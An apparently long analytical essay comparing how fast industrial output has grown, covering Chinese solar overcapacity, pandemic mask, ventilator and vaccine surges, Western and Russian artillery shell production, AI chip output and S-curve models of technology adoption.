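One wafer plant in Inner Mongolia could meet the combined solar demand of the European Union and India, according to pv magazine Australia's *China's clean tech manufacturing dominance a supply chain risk* (2026). *Assessing the drivers of regional trends in solar photovoltaic manufacturing* (Goodrich and colleagues, 2013) compares the cost of making panels in China and the United States. It attributes China's advantage mainly to larger plants and better-developed supply chains, which other countries could in principle copy.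 It is hard to say which mattered more, because large factories attract suppliers, and having suppliers nearby makes large factories easier to build.

### How much of the cost decline was learning?

A module for a large Chinese solar farm cost about 4.2 yuan per watt in 2014. In February 2026 it cost 0.71 to 0.75 yuan per watt, according to pv magazine's *Chinese PV Industry Brief* (2026), which is 83% less. The world's installed solar capacity grew about sixteenfold over that period, or four doublings, so the price fell about 35% per doubling. That is much steeper than the usual 20%, but not all of the decline came from experience.

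Recent solar panel prices are a poor measure of how efficient factories have become, partly because many companies are selling panels for less than they spend to make them. Panel prices also depend on the price of polysilicon. At 2 grams per watt, polysilicon costs about 8 US cents per watt when it sells for $39 a kilogram and less than 1 cent when it sells for $4.50. That 7-cent difference is large for a product that sold for less than 10 cents per watt from mid-2024.

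Studies that separate these causes find a smaller role for learning by doing. *Beyond the learning curve* (Nemet, 2006) attributed 43% of the fall in module costs between 1980 and 2001 to larger plants, 30% to more efficient modules and 12% to cheaper silicon, and found that experience only weakly explained the changes in these factors. *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) did a similar analysis through 2012. It found that research was the largest cause throughout, that economies of scale became almost as important after 2001, and that learning by doing contributed less than either. Both studies end before most of China's growth, so they can't show why costs fell later.

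*Drive Down the Cost* (Barwick et al., 2025) estimated that doubling a battery maker's experience cut its costs by 7.5%, after accounting for plant scale, input prices and industry-wide technical progress. Curves that compare battery costs only with cumulative output usually show a fall of around 20% per doubling. If the 7.5% estimate is right, a company's costs will fall much more slowly than those curves suggest unless it also builds bigger plants and adopts better designs.

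### Price wars and the campaign against them

By 2024 Chinese solar manufacturers were selling below cost to keep their factories busy and hold on to customers. Profits at the main companies fell 72% that year, and customers took an average of 180 days to pay, up from 69 in 2023. The industry then lost 31 billion yuan in the first three quarters of 2025, according to Jiemian's *China's solar industry enters a deeper adjustment*.

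Chinese officials call this kind of competition "involution", meaning companies work harder and harder for no gain. In 2025 the government campaigned against it, discouraging sales below cost and tightening the rules on new factories. By November polysilicon prices had risen 39% since the start of the year, but module prices had risen only 2%, according to TaiyangNews' *China’s Solar PV Manufacturing Faces Demand, Pricing Reset In 2025*. Polysilicon output fell about 27% over the year. Module capacity fell 5.8%, to 1,089 GW, which was still far more than the world could use.

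Closing more plants has proved difficult. Polysilicon producers planned to spend about $7 billion to reduce the surplus, but China's market regulator halted the plan in January 2026, according to pv magazine's *China PV module prices expected to hit $0.12/W in H2* (2026). The campaign's goals conflict, since companies that cooperate to remove capacity can also push up prices. Touriño Jacobo (2026) reported in *Top Chinese PV players’ combined deficit tops RMB10 billion in H1 2026* that the largest listed solar companies still lost more than 10 billion yuan combined in the first half of 2026.

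Demand fell at the same time. From June 2025 new solar projects in China had to sell their power at market prices, so developers rushed to finish before the deadline and connected more than 92 GW in May. In the first half of 2026 they connected 72 GW, 66% less than a year earlier. The decline is exaggerated because the rush raised the 2025 figure, and 72 GW is still above the first-half average for 2021 to 2024. The China Photovoltaic Industry Association (CPIA) expects 180 to 240 GW in all of 2026, down from about 315 GW in 2025, according to SMM's *CPIA Forecasts Potential Decline in China's New PV Installations for 2026* (2026).

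The grid is part of the problem because solar farms all produce most of their power around midday, when some provinces already have too much. At the end of 2022, Shandong and Hebei cut the midday price to a few hundredths of a yuan per kilowatt-hour. The unused share of China's available solar power is still small, but it rose from 1.7% in 2022 to 5% in 2025. Market pricing also makes an additional panel less profitable, even if the grid accepts all its power, because midday power sells for less.

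Trade barriers have changed what China exports more than how much it earns from exports. According to Ng's *China's Solar Growth to Slow Amid Rising Overseas Demand*, the United States has put duties on panels from Southeast Asian countries where Chinese companies had built factories, and India increasingly requires domestically made cells. The value of China's solar exports still rose 24% in the first half of 2026, because new factories abroad bought Chinese wafers and cells. That helps explain why China's module output fell 35% while its wafer output fell only 7%.

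Electric-car makers have also had a price war. Regulators summoned them in 2025 after a round of deep discounts, and the largest companies promised to pay suppliers within 60 days. In 2024, the European Union had added duties of up to 35% on Chinese electric cars, and the United States had raised its tariff to 100%. China's electric-car output still grew 29% in 2025. Electric cars made up only about half of new car sales in China, so manufacturers could keep growing by replacing petrol models, whereas solar companies had no comparable market left to take over.

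## What have emergency production surges since 2020 achieved?

China made twelve times as many face masks on 29 February 2020 as on 1 February. Drug companies had no approved Covid-19 vaccine until December 2020, and by the following September they were making well over a billion doses a month. American production of artillery shells had grown only 2.6-fold four years after Russia invaded Ukraine. In these emergencies buyers initially wanted far more than factories could make, whereas weak demand ended the growth of Chinese steel and solar panel production.

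### Masks

Before the pandemic, China could make about 20 million masks a day, roughly half of the world's capacity. The outbreak began just before the New Year holiday, when most factories close, so output on 1 February 2020 was only about 10 million. By 29 February it was 116 million, according to the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency. Output had doubled every eight days, partly because workers were returning from holiday. Capacity, which the holiday did not affect, rose 5.2-fold, doubling every twelve days.

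Growth continued after February. Chinese customs counted 224 billion exported masks between March and December, or about 730 million a day.

A mask machine is fairly simple. It feeds in three layers of fabric, folds them, and welds on a nose wire and ear loops. A typical automatic line makes about 100 masks a minute, so the capacity China added in February equals about 600 lines running day and night. Thousands of companies entered the business. BYD, a car and battery maker, built its own mask machines and said in March that it was making 5 million masks a day.

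The fabric soon became harder to get than the machines. A mask's filtering middle layer is melt-blown fabric, made by using hot air to blow molten plastic through tiny holes into very fine fibres. The dies with these holes require precise machining, and few companies made them. China produced about 150 tonnes of melt-blown fabric a day before the pandemic, much of it for other uses. At roughly a gram per mask, 116 million masks needed most of a day's output. The price rose from about 20,000 yuan a tonne to several hundred thousand. The state oil company Sinopec built a small melt-blown plant in Beijing in twelve days, but it already made the plastic and had a site with power and staff.

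The government also removed much of the risk of overproduction by promising to buy surplus masks that met its standards. The central bank offered 300 billion yuan in cheap loans to makers of medical supplies and other essential goods. But quality suffered in the rush. In March 2020 the Netherlands recalled 600,000 Chinese masks that fitted badly or had faulty filters, and China tightened its export checks soon after.

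The experience of American mask makers shows why spare capacity is useful in an emergency and why companies seldom keep it. 3M had kept spare capacity since the SARS outbreak of 2003 and doubled its worldwide output of N95 masks, which filter out fine particles, within about two months. Prestige Ameritech, a smaller Texas company, had expanded during the 2009 flu pandemic and almost failed when demand disappeared. In January 2020 it still had four unused N95 lines that could have made about 7 million masks a month, but it did not want to restart them without a long-term commitment from customers.

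### Ventilators

Ventilators are much more complicated than masks. In the spring of 2020 the US government expected a severe shortage of them and signed contracts with several manufacturers, two of which worked with car makers.

| Programme | Contract | Order | Original deadline | Price per ventilator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors and Ventec | $489 million | 30,000 | End of August 2020 | about $16,300 |
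| Ford and GE Healthcare | $336 million | 50,000 | Mid-July 2020 | about $6,700 |

General Motors completed its order on time, and Ford finished several weeks late. Ventec had been making a couple of hundred ventilators a month. General Motors' contract called for 6,132 by 1 June and the rest over the next three months, at about 8,000 a month. That is roughly a fortyfold increase in four months, or a doubling about every three weeks.

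Both car makers built ventilators that other companies had designed. General Motors made an existing Ventec model in an electronics plant in Kokomo, Indiana, and used its purchasing staff to find suppliers for hundreds of parts. Ford made a simple machine that runs on air pressure and was designed by a small Florida company. The pandemic had closed the companies' car plants, so workers and managers were available. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also relaxed its rules for emergency ventilators in March.

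Most of the ventilators arrived after the need had passed, because doctors had learned to treat many patients without them and the first wave had receded. By August 2020 the national stockpile held around 95,000 ventilators and had sent out roughly 15,000. Doctors also doubted that the simpler models could support the sickest Covid patients. The programmes succeeded at manufacturing, but they took four or five months, which was too slow for an epidemic that peaked in April.

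### Vaccines

The analytics company Airfinity estimated that manufacturers had made 413 million Covid-19 vaccine doses by early March 2021, 2.2 billion by the end of May and about 11.2 billion by the end of the year. The table converts these cumulative totals into monthly averages.

| Period | Doses per month (million) | Doubling time since previous period |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 to early March 2021 | about 130 | – |
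| Early March to May 2021 | about 630 | 6 weeks |
| June to December 2021 | about 1,300 | 5 months |

The first figure is slightly too high because companies had begun stockpiling doses before December. The overall scale is plausible, since health services had given about 9 billion doses by the end of 2021. Before the pandemic, the world used about 5 billion vaccine doses a year.

Vaccine companies usually wait for trial results before paying for large-scale production. Governments shortened the process by paying companies to prepare factories and make doses during the trials. By the end of 2020 the United States had committed about $13 billion to six vaccine projects. It paid Moderna to develop its vaccine and prepare production, then ordered 100 million doses for $1.5 billion. Pfizer financed its own factories, but the United States made an advance purchase commitment, agreeing to pay $1.95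 billion for the first 100 million doses if regulators authorised the vaccine and Pfizer delivered them.

American regulators had authorised three of the six funded vaccines by the end of February 2021. They authorised Novavax's in 2022 and never authorised AstraZeneca's or Sanofi's. Paying for all six was probably still sensible, because delaying a successful vaccine by a few months would have cost far more than the failed ones did.

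Companies also saved time by using existing plants. BioNTech, Pfizer's German partner, agreed in September 2020 to buy a working biotechnology plant in Marburg from Novartis. It kept the experienced staff and started making vaccine there in February 2021. Moderna transferred its process to Lonza, a Swiss contract manufacturer, and AstraZeneca licensed its vaccine to the Serum Institute of India. Engineers moving a process to another plant have to adapt it to different equipment, then make test batches to prove that the vaccine is the same.

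Pfizer's output also grew because in early 2021 the company cut the time to make and test a batch from about 110 days to 60. It had expected to make up to 1.3 billion doses that year but made around 3 billion.

Several inputs ran short as production increased. The Pfizer and Moderna vaccines wrap genetic material (mRNA) in tiny fat particles, and few companies made the special fats (lipids) required. Many manufacturers also grow cells or mix ingredients in sterile plastic bags so that they don't have to clean steel tanks between batches. Delivery times for these bags and for filters grew to many months. Pfizer had already cut its 2020 target from 100 million doses to 50 million, partly because some early raw materials did not meet its standards.

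Governments made some of these shortages worse for other countries. American companies with federal contracts could buy supplies ahead of foreign customers, and the Serum Institute complained in April 2021 that it could not get what it needed. The European Union required companies to get permission before exporting vaccines, and Italy used the rule to block 250,000 doses bound for Australia. India largely stopped exports that spring as infections surged. COVAX, a programme to share vaccines with poorer countries, had planned to deliver about 2 billion doses in 2021 but delivered fewer than half.

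The worst manufacturing failure was in Baltimore, where Emergent BioSolutions, a contract manufacturer, was making both the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines. In early 2021 material from one contaminated a batch of the other, ruining up to 15 million doses. Production stopped in April and did not resume until late July. Congressional investigators later found that the company's problems had led to the loss of nearly 400 million doses' worth of vaccine. The government had chosen the plant because it was one of the few with spare capacity, but the capacity was of little use without enough trained staff and good quality control.

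### American shells

The standard howitzer shell in NATO armies is 155 mm in diameter. One factory forges a hot steel bar into a hollow body and machines it to size. Another pours in molten explosive, which has to cool slowly to avoid cracks that could make the shell explode inside the gun. Other plants make the fuze and the propellant charge that fires the shell.

The United States was making about 14,000 of these shells a month when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. In December 2022 the Army planned to reach 20,000 a month by the following spring and 40,000 by 2025. It roughly kept to that plan, but soon set much higher targets. Most of the output figures below come from Army officials' statements at the time, and the last comes from the Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoW’s Capability and Capacity to Produce 155-Millimeter Artillery Ammunition*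 (2026).

| Target date | Target (shells per month) | Output (shells per month) |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | 20,000 | about 20,000 |
| October 2024 | 60,000 | about 40,000 |
| April 2025 | 75,000 | about 40,000 |
| October 2025 | 100,000 | 36,000 (March 2026) |

Output therefore doubled about every three years. An Army representative confirmed that output was still 36,000 in July 2026, according to Portal Obronny's *USA wydały miliardy na amunicję. Produkcja 155 mm wciąż daleko od celu*. The Army spent $4.5 billion on 155 mm production between February 2022 and September 2025, Vandiver (2026) reported in Stars and Stripes.

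The inspector general identified the steel bodies as the limiting factor, according to Military Times' *Manufacturing woes hamper US 155-mm ammo production* (2026). Figures for each plant come from Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026).

| Plant | Goal (bodies per month) | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
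| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | about 10,000 |
| Total | 101,000 | about 46,000 |

Mesquite was a new, highly automated plant that cost the Army $469 million. General Dynamics took the contract in November 2022 and opened the plant in May 2024. The company bought equipment for an older shell, the M107, and tried to adapt it to the slightly longer and heavier M795. *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts* (Altman, 2026) reports that Army officials knew this was risky but expected it to be faster than ordering new machines. Almost two years after opening, the plant had not made any shell bodies that met the specifications. General Dynamics is reportedly spending $200 million of its own money to replace the equipment. The Army now expects 20,000 bodies a month from Mesquite and another 9,000 from other suppliers by December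 2028.

The plants were making about 10,000 more steel bodies a month than the Army was getting in finished shells, so steel bodies were probably not the only problem. Some of the difference may be the time it takes to finish each body. But the Army had also missed its goal for filling and packing shells. It awarded a $635 million contract for a new artillery complex in Iowa only two months before the October 2025 deadline (Chambers, 2025, *Army invests $635M in cutting-edge artillery ammunition production facility*). A smaller plant in Kansas, which can fill 12,000 shells a month, opened in April 2026. The Army invested $36 million in it (Chambers, 2026, *The U.S. Army and Day & Zimmermann inaugurate new artillery load, assemble*). The Army expects to be able to fill 140,000 shells a month by the end of 2027.

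Explosives add another delay. The United States stopped making TNT in the 1980s and came to rely on imports, especially from Poland. The Army ordered a new TNT plant in Kentucky in late 2024 and expected it to take about four years.

### European and Russian shells

Shell production grew faster in Europe than in the United States, and faster still in Russia.

| Output | Start | Latest | Growth factor | Doubling time |
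|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 155 mm | 14,000 a month (February 2022) | 36,000 a month (March 2026) | 2.6 | 3 years |
| France, 155 mm | 30,000 a year (2022) | 60,000 a year (2026) | 2 | 4 years |
| European Union | about 300,000 a year (early 2022) | over 2 million a year (2026) | about 7 | 1.5 years |
| Russia, all large-calibre rounds | 400,000 (2021) | about 7 million (2025) | 17.5 | 1 year |

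The EU's latest figure comes from its defence commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, in Censor.NET's *EU produces more than 2 million shells per year*. It should be treated cautiously, because officials and companies often quote what factories could make rather than what they do make. For example, the chief executive of Rheinmetall, the German arms company, said in April 2026 that it had raised artillery shell production from 70,000 to 1.1 million, according to Lrytas' *Vokietija dabar gali pagaminti daugiau šaudmenų nei JAV* (2026). But in November the company cut its plan from 1.5 million a year to about 1 million, according to Großwald's *Signal No. 199 · Rheinmetall’s shell plan* (2026), so the April figure was probably capacity. Some of the increase also came from buying the Spanish shell maker Expal in 2023, which added nothing to Europe's total.

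Rheinmetall's new plant at Unterlüß is better evidence of how fast a company can build. Construction took 15 months, and the plant opened in August 2025. It was due to make 140,000 shells in 2026 and reach its full rate of 350,000 a year in 2027, according to UNN's *The new Rheinmetall plant has already delivered tens of thousands*. On that schedule, it would take about three years to go from the start of construction to full output, similar to the time the Willow Run bomber plant took in the 1940s.

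France aims to make 150,000 shells a year by 2029 and is helping to pay for a new explosive-filling installation and two machining units. But the only French company that can forge the shell bodies, Les Forges de Tarbes, entered receivership in October 2026, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armement : la France veut multiplier sa production d'obus par cinq* (2026). The state was looking for a buyer. If the forge closed, even doubling capacity at every other step would do little to raise shell output.

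Propellant supply also limits production throughout Europe. Its main ingredient is nitrocellulose, which chemical plants make by treating cotton or wood fibre with strong acid. European producers have relied heavily on short cotton fibres from China. Few communities will readily accept a new plant that holds large amounts of explosive material.

The Russian figures include mortar rounds, tank shells and rockets. Howitzer shells accounted for 3.4 million of the 7 million rounds in 2025, according to the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia expands large-calibre ammunition production and stockpiles for potential future conflicts*. That is still nearly eight times the American rate. Russia produced 400,000 rounds in 2021, according to the same service, cited in Defense News (2026), which was very low for a country with so many ammunition plants. It reopened idle plants in 2022 and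 2023 and later invested in new capacity. Growth has since slowed. Output rose from 4.5 million rounds in 2024 to 7 million in 2025, a doubling time of 19 months, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia ramps up shell production in preparation for next war* (2026).

These figures are one intelligence service's estimates of a secretive industry. Russia imported another 5 to 7 million rounds from Iran and North Korea after 2023, which suggests that its own output still fell short of what its army wanted. The Estonian service identifies concentrated nitric acid, needed for nitrocellulose, as a main bottleneck. Only two Russian plants make it in large quantities. Russia spent about €10.6 billion on ammunition in 2025, and state-owned suppliers accept such low prices that they need regular subsidies.

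### Interceptor missiles and the approach to car makers

Missiles are harder to make than shells because they contain rocket motors, guidance electronics and sensors. *Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base, and the Elusive Crisis-Era Munitions Production* (Loidolt, 2025) compares four types of missile that the United States sent to Ukraine. The government quickly ordered replacements for all four, but production responded very differently from one type to another.

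| Missile | American purchases before the war | Change in production, 2022 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Stinger (anti-aircraft) | None for 18 years | First new missiles not expected until at least mid-2026 |
| Javelin (anti-tank) | Production lines barely active | Up 14% |
| GMLRS (guided rocket) | Over 26,000 from 2017 to 2021, including foreign purchases | Up 40% |
| PAC-3 MSE (Patriot interceptor) | Over 1,000 from 2015 to 2021 | More than doubled |

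The Stinger's manufacturer had to redesign parts that nobody sold any more, and most of the people who knew how to assemble the missile by hand had retired. The Patriot's manufacturer had begun expanding its factory in 2019. Loidolt concludes that orders placed before the crisis explain the differences better than anything the government did during it. Four missiles are a small sample, and the military presumably kept buying the ones it valued most, but the details of the Stinger and Patriot cases support his explanation.

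The war with Iran in 2026 used up many American interceptors, and the Pentagon responded with unusually long contracts. One with Lockheed Martin covers seven years of PAC-3 production for $58.6 billion, according to Gulf News' *Trump says the US is 'building more weapons than ever'*. Capacity is planned to rise from about 600 a year to 2,000 by 2030, a doubling time of a little over two years. Capacity for THAAD, a longer-range interceptor, is planned to rise from 96 to 400 a year. Manufacturing lead times for critical munitions are currently 25 to 51 months, according to CSIS's *Is the Industrial Base on a Wartime Footing?* Rocket motors are the main constraint. Their makers can't easily find other customers, so capacity shrinks whenever the military buys fewer missiles.

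In April 2026 the Pentagon reportedly asked General Motors and Ford how quickly they could adapt their production lines to military equipment. Business Today described the talks as early discussions rather than contract negotiations. Car makers could probably help with trucks, machined parts and final assembly, where they have the right equipment and skills. They have no spare plants for rocket motors or explosives. They also had less reason to convert than in 1942, because they could still sell every car they wanted to make.

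### Why masks took weeks and shells took years

| | Chinese masks | American ventilators | Covid-19 vaccines | American shells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 8 days | about 3 weeks | 6 weeks, then 5 months | 3 years |
| Available plant | Many factories with space and workers | Closed car plants | Biotechnology plants | Few, old and specialised |
| Guaranteed purchase | State bought surplus | Fixed federal orders | Large orders before approval | Budgets set mostly year by year |
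| Approval | Fast, with weak checks at first | Emergency rules | Emergency rules, but strict plant inspections | Full military specifications |
| Main shortage | Melt-blown fabric | Parts | Bags, filters, lipids | Forged steel bodies |

The difference in equipment matters most. A company could buy or build a mask machine within weeks and put it in almost any clean building. A shell plant needs large presses and furnaces, which can take a year or more to order and install, and explosives require isolated sites and special permits. Shell production also has more separate steps, so a delay at one plant can hold up all the others.

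Vaccine production scaled faster than shell production even though vaccines are much harder to make, partly because they need so little material. A Pfizer dose contains 30 micrograms of mRNA, so 3 billion doses need only 90 kilograms of it. The Army missed its shell target by 64,000 a month. An M795 shell weighs about 47 kilograms, so closing that gap would mean forging, filling and moving about 3,000 tonnes of finished shells every month.

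Contracts probably account for some of the remaining difference. Vaccine makers knew they could sell every dose that worked, and mask machines could pay for themselves within weeks at emergency prices. A forging line may last for decades, but an order for one or two years of shells covers only part of its cost. Loidolt describes how repeated swings between large and small orders have made American companies reluctant to keep even their normal capacity, let alone spare plants. But longer contracts would not have fixed the machines at Mesquite.

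The American shell programme was also very small by wartime standards. Its $4.5 billion, spread over more than three and a half years, came to less than 0.005% of GDP a year, compared with 43% for all war production in 1944. The slow growth of shell output is therefore good evidence of how a neglected industry responds to moderate peacetime spending, but not of how fast a fully mobilised economy could make shells.

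## What is the fastest that physical output has ever grown?

The shortest doubling time in this history is eight days, for Chinese face mask production in February 2020. Apart from oil exporters, no sizeable country has sustained a GDP doubling time much shorter than six and a half years for a full decade.

The table below compares the main production ramps on one scale. Starting shares are rough estimates of sales divided by the country's GDP, or by world GDP for vaccines and AI accelerators (the chips that train and run AI models). Only their order of magnitude matters.

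| Case | Output, start to end | Period | Doubling time | Starting share of economy | Main source of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Single products* | | | | | |
| Chinese face masks | 10m → 116m a day | February 2020 | 8 days | under 0.01% | Returning workers, new machines in existing buildings |
| American DDT | 1,000 → 2m lb a month | April 1943 to December 1944 | 1.8 months | under 0.01% | Unclear |
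| Covid-19 vaccines | 130m → 1,300m doses a month | 2021 | 2.4 months | 0.01–0.1% | Mostly existing plants |
| American penicillin | 21bn → 7,052bn units a year | 1943 to 1945 | 2.9 months | under 0.01% | New plants, better moulds |
| American synthetic rubber | 8,000 → 753,000 tons a year | 1941 to 1944 | 5.5 months | about 0.01% | New plants |
| AI accelerators (computing capacity) | 0.12m → 3.2m H100-equivalents a quarter | Early 2023 to late 2025 | 6 months | about 0.01% | Better chips, and more of them |
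| Soviet tanks | 2,800 → 24,700 a year | 1940 to 1942 | 8 months | 0.1–1% | Conversion, evacuated plants |
| American merchant ships | 1 → 36 (index) | 1939 to 1943 | 9 months | about 0.1% | New yards |
| Chinese electric vehicles | 1.4m → 7.1m a year | 2020 to 2022 | 10 months | 0.1–1% | Converted car lines, new battery plants |
| Chinese solar modules | 11 → 627 GW a year | 2010 to 2024 | 2.4 years | 0.1–1% | New plants |
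| American 155 mm shells | 14,000 → 36,000 a month | 2022 to 2026 | 3 years | under 0.01% | Old plants, some new ones |
| *Industries* | | | | | |
| American munitions | 1 → 26 (index) | July 1940 to July 1943 | 8 months | 1–10% | Conversion and new plants |
| American aircraft (airframe weight) | 3.4m → 102m lb a month | January 1941 to May 1944 | 8 months | 0.1–1% | Mostly new plants |
| Chinese steel | 129m → 489m tonnes a year | 2000 to 2007 | 3.6 years | 1–10% | New plants |
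| Japanese steel | 7.7m → 119m tonnes a year | 1953 to 1973 | 5.1 years | 1–10% | New plants |
| Soviet steel | 4m → 18m tonnes a year | 1928 to 1940 | 5.5 years | 1–10% | New plants |
| *Whole sectors and economies* | | | | | |
| South Korean manufacturing | 1 → 5 (index) | 1960 to 1970 | about 4 years | 10–20% | New plants |
| American GDP | 1 → 1.9 (index) | 1939 to 1944 | 5 years | 100% | Idle workers, conversion, new plants |
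| South Korean GDP | 1 → 2.9 (index) | 1967 to 1977 | 6.5 years | 100% | New capacity |
| Chinese GDP | 1 → 2.8 (index) | 2001 to 2011 | 7 years | 100% | New capacity |
| Soviet industry (Western estimate) | 1 → 3.1 (index) | 1928 to 1940 | 7 years | 20–30% | New plants |

The median doubling time is about six months for the products, three and a half years for the industries, and six and a half years for the sectors and economies. This pattern is partly arithmetic, since an economy's fastest-growing parts always grow faster than the whole.

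A small starting share makes fast growth possible but doesn't cause it. Shells started from as small a share as penicillin but took more than twelve times as long to double. American munitions were already about 6% of the economy in July 1941, yet output doubled every five months over the next year. Probably nothing else that large has ever grown so fast, and converting existing factories made it possible. Among expansions that started above 1% of the economy and relied mainly on new plants, Chinese steel was the fastest, with a doubling time of 3.6 years. Binder forecasts that automation would double all physical output roughly every year, which is much faster than any of those new-plant expansions.

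### Penicillin and DDT

American penicillin output rose from 21 billion units in 1943 to 1,633 billion in 1944 and 7,052 billion in 1945, according to HistoryNet. Output doubled every two months at first and every six months afterwards. A unit measures how strongly a sample stops bacteria from growing, and equals about 0.6 micrograms of pure penicillin. Output was therefore about 13 kilograms of the pure drug in 1943 and about a tonne in 1944.

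The Oxford scientists Howard Florey and Norman Heatley brought the penicillin mould to the United States in 1941. Their contacts sent them to a Department of Agriculture laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, because of its expertise in fermentation, according to the American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin*. Producers then grew the mould on the surface of a shallow layer of liquid, so making more penicillin required more flasks. In deep-tank fermentation, stirrers and pumped air let the mould grow throughout a large tank. The tanks saved labour and cut the mould's minimum growth cycle from six days to three, according to Time's *Penicillin Production*.

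The mould also improved. *The Discovery of Penicillin* reports that a strain from a market cantaloupe made six times as much penicillin as Alexander Fleming's original. Feeding it corn steep liquor, a waste product of cornstarch factories, raised yields further. With a sixfold higher yield and a cycle half as long, the same tank could make twelve times as much penicillin in the same time. Output grew 336-fold in two years, so even if both gains came entirely within those years, more tanks and other improvements must account for the remaining factor of 28.

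Companies already had experience with fermentation before they made penicillin. They grew moulds in large vats to make citric acid for soft drinks and canned food, and Pfizer had done so since 1919, according to *Antibiotic Resistance and the Biology of History*. In 1944 Pfizer opened a large penicillin plant in a former ice factory in Brooklyn. A dose cost $20 in July 1943, according to USDA's *Penicillin opening the era of antibiotics*, and 55 cents by 1946.

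Production of DDT, an insecticide the army needed against malaria and typhus, grew even faster. According to the War Production Board, factories made 1,000 pounds a month in April 1943, 200,000 at the start of 1944 and 2 million at the end of that year. Output doubled about every five weeks through the rest of 1943 and about every three and a half months during 1944. The military was still taking most of the output, so a lack of buyers doesn't explain the slowdown.

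### AI accelerators

In *AI Chip Sales*, the research group Epoch AI estimates chip sales from company accounts and analysts' reports. It compares chips by dividing each one's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. Most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

Adding up the quarterly estimates for Nvidia and Google in Epoch AI's *AI chip production* gives the following totals.

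| Quarter | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2023 | 0.32 million | 0.12 million |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 1.82 million | 1.52 million |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 1.81 million | 3.17 million |

Over the whole period, computing capacity doubled every six months and the number of chips doubled every twelve. From late 2024 to late 2025, the number of chips did not grow, but their total capacity doubled. Production was less flat than the chip count suggests, because Nvidia almost stopped selling the H20, a less powerful chip for China, and because each of its newer B200 chips contains two large pieces of silicon, while the H100 has one. Still, much of the growth in computing capacity came from better designs rather than more manufacturing.

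The starting date also makes the growth rate look higher. Nvidia sold about 150,000 AI chips in the first quarter of 2023, down from about 226,000 in the second quarter of 2022. Its unit sales doubled every 11 months between early 2023 and late 2025, but only every 18 months if the count starts in the second quarter of 2022.

Growth in the computing capacity that chipmakers sell each quarter has slowed from about sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, a doubling time of nine months, according to Epoch AI's estimate of October 2026. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch's earlier estimate for the same quarter of 2025 was about the same number of chips,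 but the 2026 shipments had about 2.5 times the computing capacity.

### The fastest decades of national growth

In World Bank figures, South Korea's GDP grew about 11% a year between 1967 and 1977, and China's grew nearly as fast between 2001 and 2011. Some oil exporters with small populations, such as Libya in the 1960s, grew faster when new wells opened, but their growth was closer to a rapid increase in the output of a single product. Manufacturing can grow faster than the rest of an economy for a long time. South Korea's manufacturing output grew by 17 to 18% a year in the 1960s, probably the fastest decade of manufacturing growth in any sizeable country.

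Wartime America may have grown faster than any of these economies for a few years. According to the current official national accounts, real GDP rose 92% between 1939 and 1944, and 50% between 1941 and 1944. The War Production Board's figures showed a rise of only a fifth over those last three years. The gap shows how much these estimates depend on the prices that statisticians assign to weapons and military services. Even at the official rates, GDP would take more than five years to double.

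### S-curves

A successful new technology usually follows an S-curve. At first it grows exponentially, but its market share is so small that the growth looks almost flat. Then its share and yearly additions become large, until the market fills up and growth levels off (Farmer, 2025, *How forging ahead with Net Zero could make Britain money*).

Researchers mostly fit one of two equations to such data. If Q is the amount in use, K the ceiling it approaches and r a constant, the growth rate at any moment is:

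- logistic curve: r × (1 − Q/K)
- Gompertz curve: r × ln(K/Q)

The two curves differ most in the early stages. The next table indexes the growth rate to 100 when a technology has reached 0.1% of its ceiling.

| Share of ceiling | Logistic | Gompertz |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 100 |
| 1% | 99 | 67 |
| 10% | 90 | 33 |
| 50% | 50 | 10 |
| 90% | 10 | 1.5 |

Growth on a logistic curve barely slows until the technology has taken a noticeable part of its market, whereas growth on a Gompertz curve slows from the beginning, as DDT output did. Early data can't establish the ceiling for either curve, because they fit a wide range of ceilings almost equally well. Both curves describe the amount in use. Factory output can peak and then fall once that amount stops growing, as Chinese cement output has.

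Moore noted that a commodity's output tends to grow quickly at first and then more slowly, citing Arthur Burns's study of American production since 1870. To gauge the effect, he removed the eight commodities in his index that had grown by more than 5% a year between 1914 and 1939, including aluminium, rayon and petroleum. Without them, the output of materials rose 27% in the first three years of World War I instead of 32%.

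Growth records for energy technologies cover longer periods. In a 2009 article in Nature, Gert Jan Kramer and Martin Haigh of Shell compared the worldwide growth of technologies such as nuclear power, liquefied natural gas and wind. Under their rule, a successful energy source grows about tenfold a decade, or 26% a year, until it supplies roughly 1% of the world's energy, and then adds a fairly constant amount each year. Haigh explained in Shell's *Can renewable deployment be exponential* (2020) that much of the background work concerned limits on how fast industry could produce the necessary materials.

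Solar power has broken that rule. It passed 1% of world energy around 2020, by one common measure, and its generation was still growing by more than 25% a year in 2024. The rule came from a handful of technologies, most of them large power plants or fuel systems, so it was perhaps never likely to hold for solar panels, which factories make by the million.

Growth slows sooner in individual countries than worldwide, because world growth can continue as new countries start building. In 2021, Aleh Cherp and colleagues fitted logistic and Gompertz curves to the growth of wind and solar power in 60 countries. Where growth had already stopped accelerating, the fastest yearly addition was typically 0.8% of the country's electricity supply for onshore wind and 0.6% for solar.

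Energy technologies that end up larger tend to take longer to grow. This is true of both power plants and the devices that use their power. Researchers usually measure the duration as the time from 10% to 90% of the ceiling, which on a logistic curve is 4.4/r, where r is the early exponential growth rate. That is a little over six years when r is 0.7 a year and 44 years when r is 0.1.

### The problem with famous successes

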